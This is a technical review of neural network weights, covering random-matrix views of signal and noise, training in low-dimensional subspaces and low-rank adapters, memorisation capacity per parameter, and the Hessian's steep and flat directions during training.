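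| Model and deletion | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention outliers | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, as many values from the bulk as it has outliers | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 7,013 bulk values from value matrices | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

The top row confirms that large singular values matter, although "all outliers" here means about a third of the attention matrices' singular values. The outlier and bulk deletions also used different models, which weakens the comparison. The bottom row is the strongest evidence against the rule. Deleting about 219 small singular values from each value matrix, about a fifth of its spectrum, reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Deleting 47,676 bulk singular values from the same model's output matrices lowered it by only 5.4 points.

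The band edge can still be a useful guide to pruning. Berlyand and colleagues took an image transformer with 85.1% accuracy, removed 70% of the weights in its prunable layers, and then fine-tuned it briefly. Accuracy was 71.5% when they pruned directly by the edge and 67.4% when they deleted the smallest weights. It reached 77.9% with a method that used the edge only to set each layer's budget and then restored the most useful weights. Berlyand and colleagues do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise.

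### What a random-looking spectrum can hide

The rule assumes that training adds signal to random noise and leaves the noise unchanged. A spectrum inside the band cannot confirm this, because rotating a matrix's input or output directions changes what it computes but not its singular values. Training could therefore turn all the singular vectors towards useful directions while every eigenvalue stays inside the band.

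Thamm and colleagues give an extreme example in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher" network with random weights. A perfect student's weights would also look random, so an analysis based on random matrix theory would find no information in them, even though they contain everything the student learned.

Thamm and colleagues found a milder version in their own experiments. A lazily trained network reached 50.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 55.2% for ordinary training, while the spectrum of its second hidden layer hardly changed. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the small changes accounted for about eight points. They suggest subtracting the initial weights and analysing the difference, which tests the premise more directly but requires a saved copy of the initial weights.

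### Spectra without an edge

In many larger networks, no gap separates outliers from a band. Martin and Mahoney described five phases of training, which run from a random-looking spectrum, through a band with a few outliers, to a heavy-tailed spectrum, in which eigenvalues thin out gradually over a wide range. In a sixth phase, caused by too much regularisation, the rank collapses. LeNet's spectrum resembled a band with outliers, while AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined had heavy tails. As they reduced the batch size (the number of examples per training update) from 500 to 2, the spectra of a small AlexNet's fully connected layers went from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose.

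A heavy tail undermines the rule because it has no natural cutoff. The rank doesn't provide one either, since *SETOL* notes that well-trained rectangular matrices generally keep full rank. Fitting the law to part of such a spectrum still gives an edge, but that edge depends on the fitting method. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) instead uses a heavy-tailed variant of the law, which often describes trained matrices well. Martin and Mahoney use heavy-tailed random matrices to model the strongly correlated signal, so a good fit to such a model doesn't imply that nothing was learned.

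It is less certain whether the tails follow a true power law, in which the density falls as a fixed power of the eigenvalue. Thamm and colleagues' tests rejected a power law in six of eight cases. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) points out that no test reliably distinguishes a power law from a log-normal curve without very large samples. A matrix's shape also affects how heavy its tail appears, according to *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025). The fitted exponent may still be useful, since *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes it as strongly predictive of performance. But performance can be predicted without knowing which of a network's directions are signal, and the objection to a cutoff applies to any smooth tail.

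### Size and usefulness

A direction's contribution to the output depends on its input as well as its singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and an input activation of 50 contributes 5 to the output, while one with a singular value of 2 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.

Some outliers reflect damage. Suppose one entry of the 4,000 by 1,000 noise matrix grows to 63. That entry alone is a rank-one signal of strength 63²/4,000, or about 1, and produces an outlier near 2.5. Shuffling the entries destroys any pattern among them but keeps the large entry, so the outlier remains. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that such outliers appear just as test accuracy collapses late in training. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls them correlation traps and treats them as possible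 signs of overfitting.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studies the matrix that turns a language model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Xu changed this vector along the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least, and compared this with random changes of the same length. In all ten models, changes along the weak directions moved the scores less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

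This happens because the weak directions account for much of the difference between the scores of the most likely words. After "She poured the milk into the", those words might be "cup" and "glass". A small change in the difference between their scores can reverse the prediction, while a large change among the scores of thousands of implausible words has almost no effect. Singular values don't reflect this because they weight all words equally. However, a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

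Xu then reduced the matrix's rank by 5%, 10% and 20%. Removing the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions, in every model and at every level. Removing the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on predictions increased the loss less than random removal in all ten models at 10% and 20%.

Reweighting the spectrum without deleting anything gives similarly mixed results. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, flattened or sharpened the spectra of MLP matrices in five models. Their setting of −0.15 flattens the spectrum, lowering a singular value from 4 to 3.2 times the geometric mean, for example, and raising another from 0.25 to 0.31 times the mean. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics problems from 32.4% to 55.1% when it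 had to answer without showing its reasoning. That was the best of nine settings, and many other scores barely changed or got worse. Still, flattening should not produce such a gain if the small singular values carry only noise.

### Noise defined by its effect

Given these results, noise should be defined by its effect on behaviour rather than by size or randomness. A direction is noise for a particular behaviour on particular inputs if removing it changes that behaviour by no more than a stated tolerance. By this definition, the random frozen layers were not noise, even though they were never trained, while a large outlier that no input activates would be noise.

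Under this definition, the same values can be noise on one test and signal on another. When Dewage and colleagues deleted 139,423 bulk values from LLaMA-1-7B, the model's score fell by 0.2 points on PIQA and 0.7 on HellaSwag, so the deleted values look like noise on those tests. Its MMLU score fell from 35.2% to 29.2%, a loss of more than half its margin over guessing.

Measuring the effect of each deletion directly takes a lot of compute, because every candidate requires another run of the network. Newer compression methods approximate these effects instead. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) uses gradients on a sample of text to estimate how much setting each singular value to zero would change the loss. Because such methods score each direction separately, they can miss redundancy. If two directions carry the same information, removing both may destroy a capability even if removing either one changes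 nothing. Showing that a set of directions is noise therefore requires deleting the whole set together.

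## How few numbers it takes to train or retrain a network

Deleting directions from a trained matrix shows which of them the finished network relies on. Researchers have also let training adjust only a few numbers and measured how much the network still learns. Adjusting a few hundred can be enough for a network to learn to recognise handwritten digits, and adjusting 13 was enough to improve a large language model's mathematics. These results don't show how many numbers a network needs to run, which may be far more than training has to adjust.

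### Training in a random subspace

The standard method comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They gave a network with D parameters its usual random starting weights, θ₀, and froze them. They then drew a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, froze that as well, and set the weights to

```
θ = θ₀ + P z
```

Only the d numbers in z change during training. They start at zero, so the network begins at its ordinary starting point. Changing any one of them shifts all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. The intrinsic dimension of training is the smallest d that works, which can be found by repeating the training with larger and larger d.

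Li and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem whose answer they could calculate. It has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These conditions are ten linear equations, Aθ = b, where each row of A has ones for one group and zeros elsewhere. Each equation removes one dimension, so the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set. Raising one parameter in a solution and lowering another in the same group by the same amount gives another solution.

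Substituting the restricted weights into the equations gives

```
(A P) z = b − A θ₀
```

This is a system of ten equations in d unknowns with random coefficients. If d is 10, AP is a square random matrix, which is invertible with probability 1, so exactly one z solves the problem. If d is 9, there are more equations than unknowns, and they contradict each other with probability 1. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, which is the 1,000 parameters minus the 990 dimensions of the solution set. For the same reason, a random line in three-dimensional space meets a plane but misses another line.

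The solution set of a real network is usually curved, so a random subspace may miss it even when their dimensions add up to at least D. Real networks also rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so researchers have to choose what counts as a solution. Li and colleagues required 90% of the performance of a normally trained network. They had tried requiring full performance, but the resulting dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as D.

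### The image tasks

The figures from 2018 concern networks that are tiny by today's standards.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits, pixels shuffled the same way in every image | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
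| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The 90% threshold is lenient. If a normally trained network classifies 98% of digits correctly, the threshold is about 88%, so a network that makes six times as many errors still passes. For the small photographs, the dimensions in the table correspond to an accuracy of only about 50%.

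The clearest result came from 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths, trained on the digits. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added parameter therefore added one dimension to the set of solutions. Good solutions are so plentiful in a large network that a random slice through its parameter space will usually contain one, though this does not imply that the loss is flat around them.

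The intrinsic dimension also depends on how well the network suits the task. LeNet is designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and shuffling the pixels raised its intrinsic dimension from 290 to 1,400. The fully connected network's design does not rely on pixel order, and its intrinsic dimension stayed at 750.

A network can only memorize random labels, so Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the training images. The network needed 190,000 free numbers for 50,000 images, or 3.8 per label. A random choice among ten digits carries about 3.3 bits of information, so the labels together carry about 166,000 bits, less than one bit per free number. A low intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the task having a simple regularity to learn.

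One can store the digit classifier as 750 numbers plus the random seeds that regenerate θ₀ and P. This takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 for the full list of weights. The compression applies only to the network that training found inside the subspace. A normally trained network has different weights and is more accurate, and the experiment provides no short description of it. Even the compressed classifier has to be expanded into all 199,210 weights before it can process an image.

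### From fine-tuning to low-rank adapters

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the idea to pretrained language models, replacing the random θ₀ with weights already learned from a large body of text. With 200 free numbers, the model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger pretrained models tended to need fewer numbers.

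When training starts from pretrained weights, the 200 numbers describe only the difference between the pretrained network and the retrained one. A seed can regenerate random starting weights, but pretrained weights come from a long training run and can't be regenerated as easily.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same idea in a more practical form. It freezes each pretrained matrix W and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, write the result as

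```
W + (a/r) B A
```

Here A has r rows, B has r columns, and a is a fixed scale. The product BA has rank at most r. Adapting a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns takes 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16, whereas W has 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Only the change BA has low rank, and the adapted matrix usually keeps full rank.

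Random subspace training fixes its directions in advance, while LoRA learns them. LoRA's possible updates also don't form a subspace, because the sum of two rank-one matrices generally has rank two.

LoRA works well with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters this way on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 7, for about $9 of computing. They suggest that the adapter quickly learns the format of reasoning that earns rewards and leaves most of the model's knowledge unchanged. Six extra problems are weak evidence for this, but later work with far smaller updates makes it more plausible.

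### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. To go lower, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each frozen matrix, which separates the matrix into input directions V, output directions U and strengths Σ. It keeps the r strongest of each and changes the weights to

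```
W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ
```

The P matrices are random, fixed, and r by r. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. From right to left in the formula, Vᵀ picks out the input's components along the r chosen directions, the small matrix mixes them, and UΣ maps the mixture onto W's output directions. The main experiments used r = 2, so each update could only remix a matrix's two strongest existing channels. Larger values of r gave worse results.

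The test model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model with 7.6 billion parameters. It has 28 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, so using one number per matrix gives 196 numbers in total. Sharing numbers between matrices reduces the total to 13 or even one. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes.

The test was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The team compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct final answer, with supervised training on written solutions.

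| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, and worked best when it trained at least a million numbers. With reinforcement learning, training a single number raised the score by about 4 points.

The paper also reports a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, in a separate set of experiments that trained the model on harder problems and took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from an earlier study. In those experiments, training 13 numbers raised the GSM8K score to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The 76% baseline is the right one for comparing the two kinds of training, but the same untrained model scored 12 points higher in the other set-up. Some of the 15-point gain in the table may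 therefore come from learning to present answers in the way the test expects.

Presentation is less likely to explain all the gains on harder tests. In the second set of experiments, the average score over six mathematics tests was 40.3% for the untrained model, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87%.

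Smaller models needed larger updates. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training 16 numbers gave 29% of the full gain, and training 252 gave 80%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Both patterns would make sense if the necessary skills come from pretraining, because a model that already has more of them should need a smaller update.

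### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues offer an explanation based on information content. Supervised training raises the probability of every token in a written solution, including choices of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right. The training signal doesn't mark which tokens matter, so the model has to learn them all. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem itself. This text contains a lot of random variation, but only the rewards carry information about the task, and k right-or-wrong rewards carry at most k bits. Features that lead to correct answers are rewarded consistently, while irrelevant ones vary from sample to sample and tend to cancel out.

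The team presents this argument as a hypothesis. With 7,500 problems, four solutions to each and three passes through the data, the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208. The argument explains why reinforcement learning could need less capacity than supervised training, but not why 208 bits are enough. The team suggests they are enough because the model already contains the knowledge needed to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

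The gap may instead arise because the supervised model was trained to imitate solutions it would not have written itself. The paper acknowledges that training on the model's own solutions might change the result.

Tan and colleagues tested the information argument more directly by training the same kind of adapter on a small Qwen model, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition. To estimate how much each adapter had memorised, they measured how much better it predicted its training answers than comparable new ones, then subtracted the same difference measured in adapters trained on other sums. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning about 57.

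In a second task, random codes were hidden among the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none. During reinforcement learning, the model almost never guessed a code, so it was almost never rewarded for one. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already produce, although the evidence comes from two artificial tasks and one small model.

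### A shared subspace for many models

If small updates can adapt one model to many tasks, the updates for different tasks might also resemble each other. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes more broadly that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces of their weights, whatever their task or starting point.

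Their method works on one layer at a time:

1. Stack the layer's weights from all the models and subtract a mean.
2. Choose one or two axes of the weight tensor, such as the rows of a matrix.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions along each chosen axis, across all the models.
4. Keep the top directions and project each model's weights onto them.
5. Run the rebuilt models and compare them with the originals.

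They applied this to 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. Sixteen or fewer directions captured most of the variance in each layer. To test whether the directions carry over to new tasks, they used them to rebuild the adapters for nine tasks left out of the analysis. The original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 when the directions came from 50 other adapters, 66.1 with 150 and 72.3 with 450. A good basis for new tasks thus required hundreds of adapters.

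One experiment kept 16 directions for a collection of about 500 vision transformers (image classifiers that use the transformer design). Models from the collection averaged 94.1% accuracy when rebuilt from those directions, against 94.4% for the originals. For five models from outside the collection, rebuilding lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

Describing a matrix with sixteen shared directions takes more than sixteen numbers. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, compressing one axis to 16 directions leaves 16 × 768 = 12,288 numbers for each model, and compressing both leaves 16 × 16 = 256. A transformer has dozens of such matrices, and the shared directions and the mean must also be stored. When the team froze the shared directions and trained only the coefficients for a new image task, each vision transformer had about 10,000 coefficients to train. This method reached 90.1%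 on a set of flower photographs, compared with 98.8% for full training.

In many of the collections, the models also share a pretrained base. All 500 Mistral adapters were trained on the same frozen model, and the 50 Llama models in the study are fine-tuned versions of one model. Many of the 177 GPT-2 models come from a single uploader's series, named after software projects. Models that start from the same weights and change only slightly will be similar.

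Subtracting the mean doesn't solve this problem. If the method compresses one axis of a matrix, the mean is a single vector, so most of the common base stays in the data and helps determine the main directions. If it compresses both axes, the mean is an entire matrix, so each rebuilt model starts from the average model and the few directions describe only how it differs from that average.

For a fairer test, the team used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, each trained from a separate random start, on datasets ranging from house numbers to medical scans. They rebuilt each of five classifiers from directions found in the other eight. Average accuracy barely changed when they kept enough directions for 95% of the variance, but it fell from 81.00% to 77.91% at 80% of the variance and to 56.69% at 60%.

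Here, though, the directions describe single kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. A 3 by 3 kernel has nine numbers, so the whole space has only nine dimensions. The result shows that independently trained networks build their kernels from similar small patterns, but not that they combine those patterns in similar ways. In a related experiment with the same 80% threshold, each model still needed about 2.1 million coefficients.

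A test on full matrices gave a weaker result. It used 20 networks trained from scratch, each generating one three-dimensional shape. After reconstruction, the average distance from the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087, even though the directions came from the same 20 networks. The evidence for shared subspaces is therefore much stronger for adapters and fine-tuned models than for networks in general.

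### How many bits a parameter stores

Counting free numbers does not measure how much information each one holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random token sequences. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

The amount a model has memorised can be calculated from its predictions. If the model gives a sequence probability p, the sequence can be compressed to −log₂ p bits. In a later version of the test by Tan and colleagues, each sequence has 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, so storing it without the model takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model compresses it to 100 bits, the model must have stored 604 bits about it. Training on more sequences raises the total until the model can store no more.

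The 2025 study found that GPT-style models have a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other tests give different figures for capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, based on synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorise random labels. So capacity depends on what a model stores and how it is trained, as well as on its size.

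Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter in a small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters on MLP layers stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers.

They also attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights. At first it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the random network's outputs were too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to scale the outputs raised this to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for a pretrained network with the same addition. An adapter can therefore memorise arbitrary data without pretraining, whereas the gains from 13 numbers depended heavily on which pretrained model was used.

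Storage capacity also limits how far we can compress a trained network. If a network has memorised a certain number of random bits, no description of it can be much shorter than that, because random data can't be compressed. One model in the 2025 study had 6.86 million parameters and memorised 25 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 110 million bits, so no method could shrink it more than about 4.4 times without losing some of what it had memorised.

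At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could store about 27 billion bits. Nobody knows how much of that capacity the model uses, since ordinary text is full of patterns that take less space to store than random data. But the 208-bit update contains none of the information stored in the pretrained weights, and it has no effect without them.

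## Flat directions in the loss and the path of training

Training in random subspaces showed that large networks have many good settings of their weights, but not what the loss looks like around those settings or how ordinary training reaches one. A 2018 paper argued that training takes place almost entirely in the subspace of about ten dimensions along which the loss curves most sharply. When researchers later confined training to that subspace, the loss stopped falling.

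### The Hessian

The gradient of the loss lists its slope along each parameter. The Hessian is a table of how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors. For example, the loss 50x² + 0.01y², with parameters x and y, has slopes 100x and 0.02y, so its curvatures are 100 along x and 0.02 along y. This loss forms a valley with steep walls along x and a gently sloping floor along y.

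Most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero, partly because the network usually has more parameters than constraints on them. If a network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, its Hessian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each output on each example. Such a network with a million parameters, ten outputs and 5,000 training images has at most 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 95% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero.

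Redundancy inside the network, such as the freedom to rescale individual ReLU units, adds more flat directions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that low-dimensional activations also add them. If the activations of a 100-unit layer span only 90 dimensions and feed another 100 units, the weights between the two layers can change along 10 × 100 = 1,000 directions without affecting the output on the training data.

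### The small-subspace argument

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, reasoned as follows:

1. In a task with k classes, the Hessian has about k large eigenvalues, and the rest are small.
2. After a short period of training, the gradient lies almost entirely in the subspace of the top k eigenvectors.
3. That subspace changes only slowly.
4. A small step of size η along the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². A step that uses only the part of g in the top subspace should therefore lower it by nearly as much.

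They concluded that "learning may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace".

They had good evidence for the first three premises. In a digit classifier with about 90,000 parameters, a convolutional network, and the larger ResNet-18, the gradient soon moved into the top ten directions. The subspace spanned by those directions stayed largely the same after about 100 steps, while the subspace of the next ten kept changing. For a wider range of networks, they used a test that required less computation, the cosine between the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the Hessian. They estimated that a random vector in the top subspace would score about 0.87, and the measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

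They also solved a toy classification problem in which the gradient always stays in the top subspace. In the version they solved exactly, the loss is perfectly flat in every other direction. The toy problem therefore has no gently sloping directions outside the top subspace, and couldn't show whether a real network makes progress along them.

### Training with and without the steep directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the conclusion directly. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews.

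Once the part of the gradient in the steep subspace was about 95% as long as the full gradient, they continued training in two ways. One kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, and the other kept only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step so that it was never out of date.

Training confined to the steep directions stopped reducing the loss, which rose slowly in the long run. Training confined to the remaining directions worked as well as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. The steep directions stopped helping even though the networks had not finished learning. When the restriction began, the convolutional network classified only about 53% of its training images correctly.

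The valley shows how this can happen. At x = 0.1 and y = 10, the gradient is (10, 0.2), so x accounts for 100/100.04, or 99.96%, of its squared length. But x contributes only 0.5 to the loss while y contributes 1, so steps along x can remove at most a third of the loss.

Random variation between batches keeps SGD at such points. With a step size of 0.001, following the gradient moves x from 0.1 to 0.09 and lowers the loss by 0.095. If noise also shifts x by about 0.044 in either direction, the loss rises by 0.095 on average. The two effects cancel, so x stays about 0.1 from the valley floor and the gradient keeps pointing mostly along x. Each step along y lowers the loss by only 0.00004, but if there is no noise along y, this progress accumulates and the loss along y halves in about 17,000 steps.

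The flaw in the 2018 argument is therefore its estimate of how much each step lowers the loss. The estimate, η‖g‖², ignores curvature, and noise raises the loss a lot where curvature is high.

Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise by switching a digit classifier from SGD to gradients computed on the whole training set. The share of the gradient in steep directions quickly fell from near 1 to near 0, then rose again when they switched back. Yet networks trained by the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space.

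A large step size can also align the gradient with the steep directions, even without noise. The highest curvature rises until each step overshoots the floor of the valley in the loss, and the weights bounce between its walls. Training confined to the steep directions still failed in this case, and it also failed with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

### Later tests of the split

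A proof by Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, supports this account. They showed that if a loss is made of quadratic terms and its steep curvatures are much larger than the others, there is a range of step sizes at which steps along the steep directions raise the expected loss while steps along the rest lower it. In the valley example, with equally noisy gradients along x and y, this range runs from 0.001 to about 0.0021.

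The steep directions still matter for stability. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the experiment with the switch at different times. When they switched at step 30, training in the steep subspace made progress only until about step 50. Training without the steep directions often reached a lower loss than SGD, but the curvature kept growing, and training often diverged at larger step sizes. When they varied the weights on the two parts of the update, they got the highest test accuracies by weighting the steep part relatively more.

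Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, used the split to speed up training. In a transformer with 2 million parameters, tripling only the part of each update outside the steep subspace made training much faster, but tripling the whole update made it diverge. In ResNet-18, they halved the steep part and quadrupled the rest, and after 50 passes through the data the network matched the accuracy of ordinary training after 200. An approximate version of the method roughly halved the training time of language models with 72 and 134 million parameters. This extends the evidence to larger networks, though they are still small for language models.

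*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) found the same split when four copies of a network trained separately and had their weights averaged every five steps. The copies differed mostly along steep directions, as one would expect if noise is strongest there.

### Small subspaces that do work

Training can fail in the ten steepest directions and still not need every direction. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measures how a small change to each starting weight affects every final weight. The resulting matrix is the training Jacobian. A singular value of 1 means that training preserves the size of a small shift in the starting weights along the corresponding direction.

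Their main network had 4,810 parameters and classified small images of digits. About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, and the corresponding shifts also kept their direction. Training stretched shifts along about 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750. Training confined to the most stretched or the most shrunken directions worked with somewhere between 300 and 1,000 of them. When they started with the directions that training left unchanged, they needed about 4,000 directions, including roughly 1,000 from outside that group.

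Moving the final weights along the unchanged directions had almost no effect on predictions for new digits. For images of random noise, it had about as much effect as moving them along other directions did. A direction can therefore be flat for the data a network was trained on without being flat for other inputs.

Belrose and Scherlis call the unchanged directions the "bulk", but Song and colleagues use the same word for all directions outside the steep subspace. In this ten-class network, Song and colleagues' bulk would have 4,800 dimensions and include most of the directions that training stretches or shrinks, so the two results are compatible. Belrose and Scherlis also examined LeNet-5, which has 61,706 parameters, and again found most singular values close to 1. Computing them took hundreds of CPU-days, so the method is impractical for large models.

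Much smaller subspaces can work if they are chosen using an earlier training run. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021), Li, Tan and colleagues trained a network normally, saved its weights after each pass through the data, and used PCA to find the main directions in which the weights had moved. They then returned to the starting weights and trained only along those directions. For ResNet8, which has 78,330 parameters, 15 directions gave 85.2% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. A random subspace of 7,982 dimensions had given 58.4%.

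They repeated this on a 100-class version of the task with 11 networks of 0.78 to 28.5 million parameters. With 40 directions taken from 100 passes of ordinary training, each network's accuracy was higher than that of its normally trained counterpart or within half a percentage point of it. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 120 directions gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for normal training.

These subspaces are small partly because they were chosen in hindsight. If we know the final weights, a single direction is enough, because the line from the starting weights to the final ones contains the trained network. Specifying the directions also takes a lot of information, more than a billion numbers for 40 directions in the largest network.

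However, retraining improved on the saved weights. The largest network had an accuracy of 58.4% after 50 passes, and retraining it in the subspace taken from those passes gave 68.7%. Some of this gain probably came from reducing noise. The ordinary run reached a similar accuracy, 68.9%, only after its step size was reduced.

Li, Tan and colleagues' result concerns a different kind of subspace from the 2018 argument, although they presented the two as agreeing. In the valley example, y falls steadily from 10 towards 0 while x fluctuates by about 0.1. PCA on the whole path would pick out y, but the steepest direction is x. A path can therefore have few dimensions even though training fails when confined to the few steepest directions.

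### Measuring flatness by volume

Counting near-zero curvatures is a rough way to measure how freely the weights can change. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function, measures the volume of low-loss settings instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The local learning coefficient is then

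```
λ = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of   log V(ε) / log ε
```

For a loss of x² + y², the parameter settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Each parameter with quadratic curvature adds 1/2 to λ, so 2λ acts as an effective parameter count.

The loss x²y² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the settings with loss below ε form a cross. Within the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the cross has an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the cross's area by a factor of only about six, from 1.32 to 0.22. The logarithm does not change the exponent in the limit, so λ is 1/2.

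| Loss in two parameters | Zero curvatures at the origin | λ | Effective parameters, 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

At the origin, the loss x²y² has no curvature in any direction. Either parameter can move alone without raising the loss, but moving both raises it. The loss x⁴, as a function of the same two parameters, also has two zero curvatures at the origin but a smaller λ, so the number of zero curvatures doesn't determine λ.

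*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the coefficient also stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. For example, rescaling y in the valley can make the floor as steep as the walls, but λ stays at 1.

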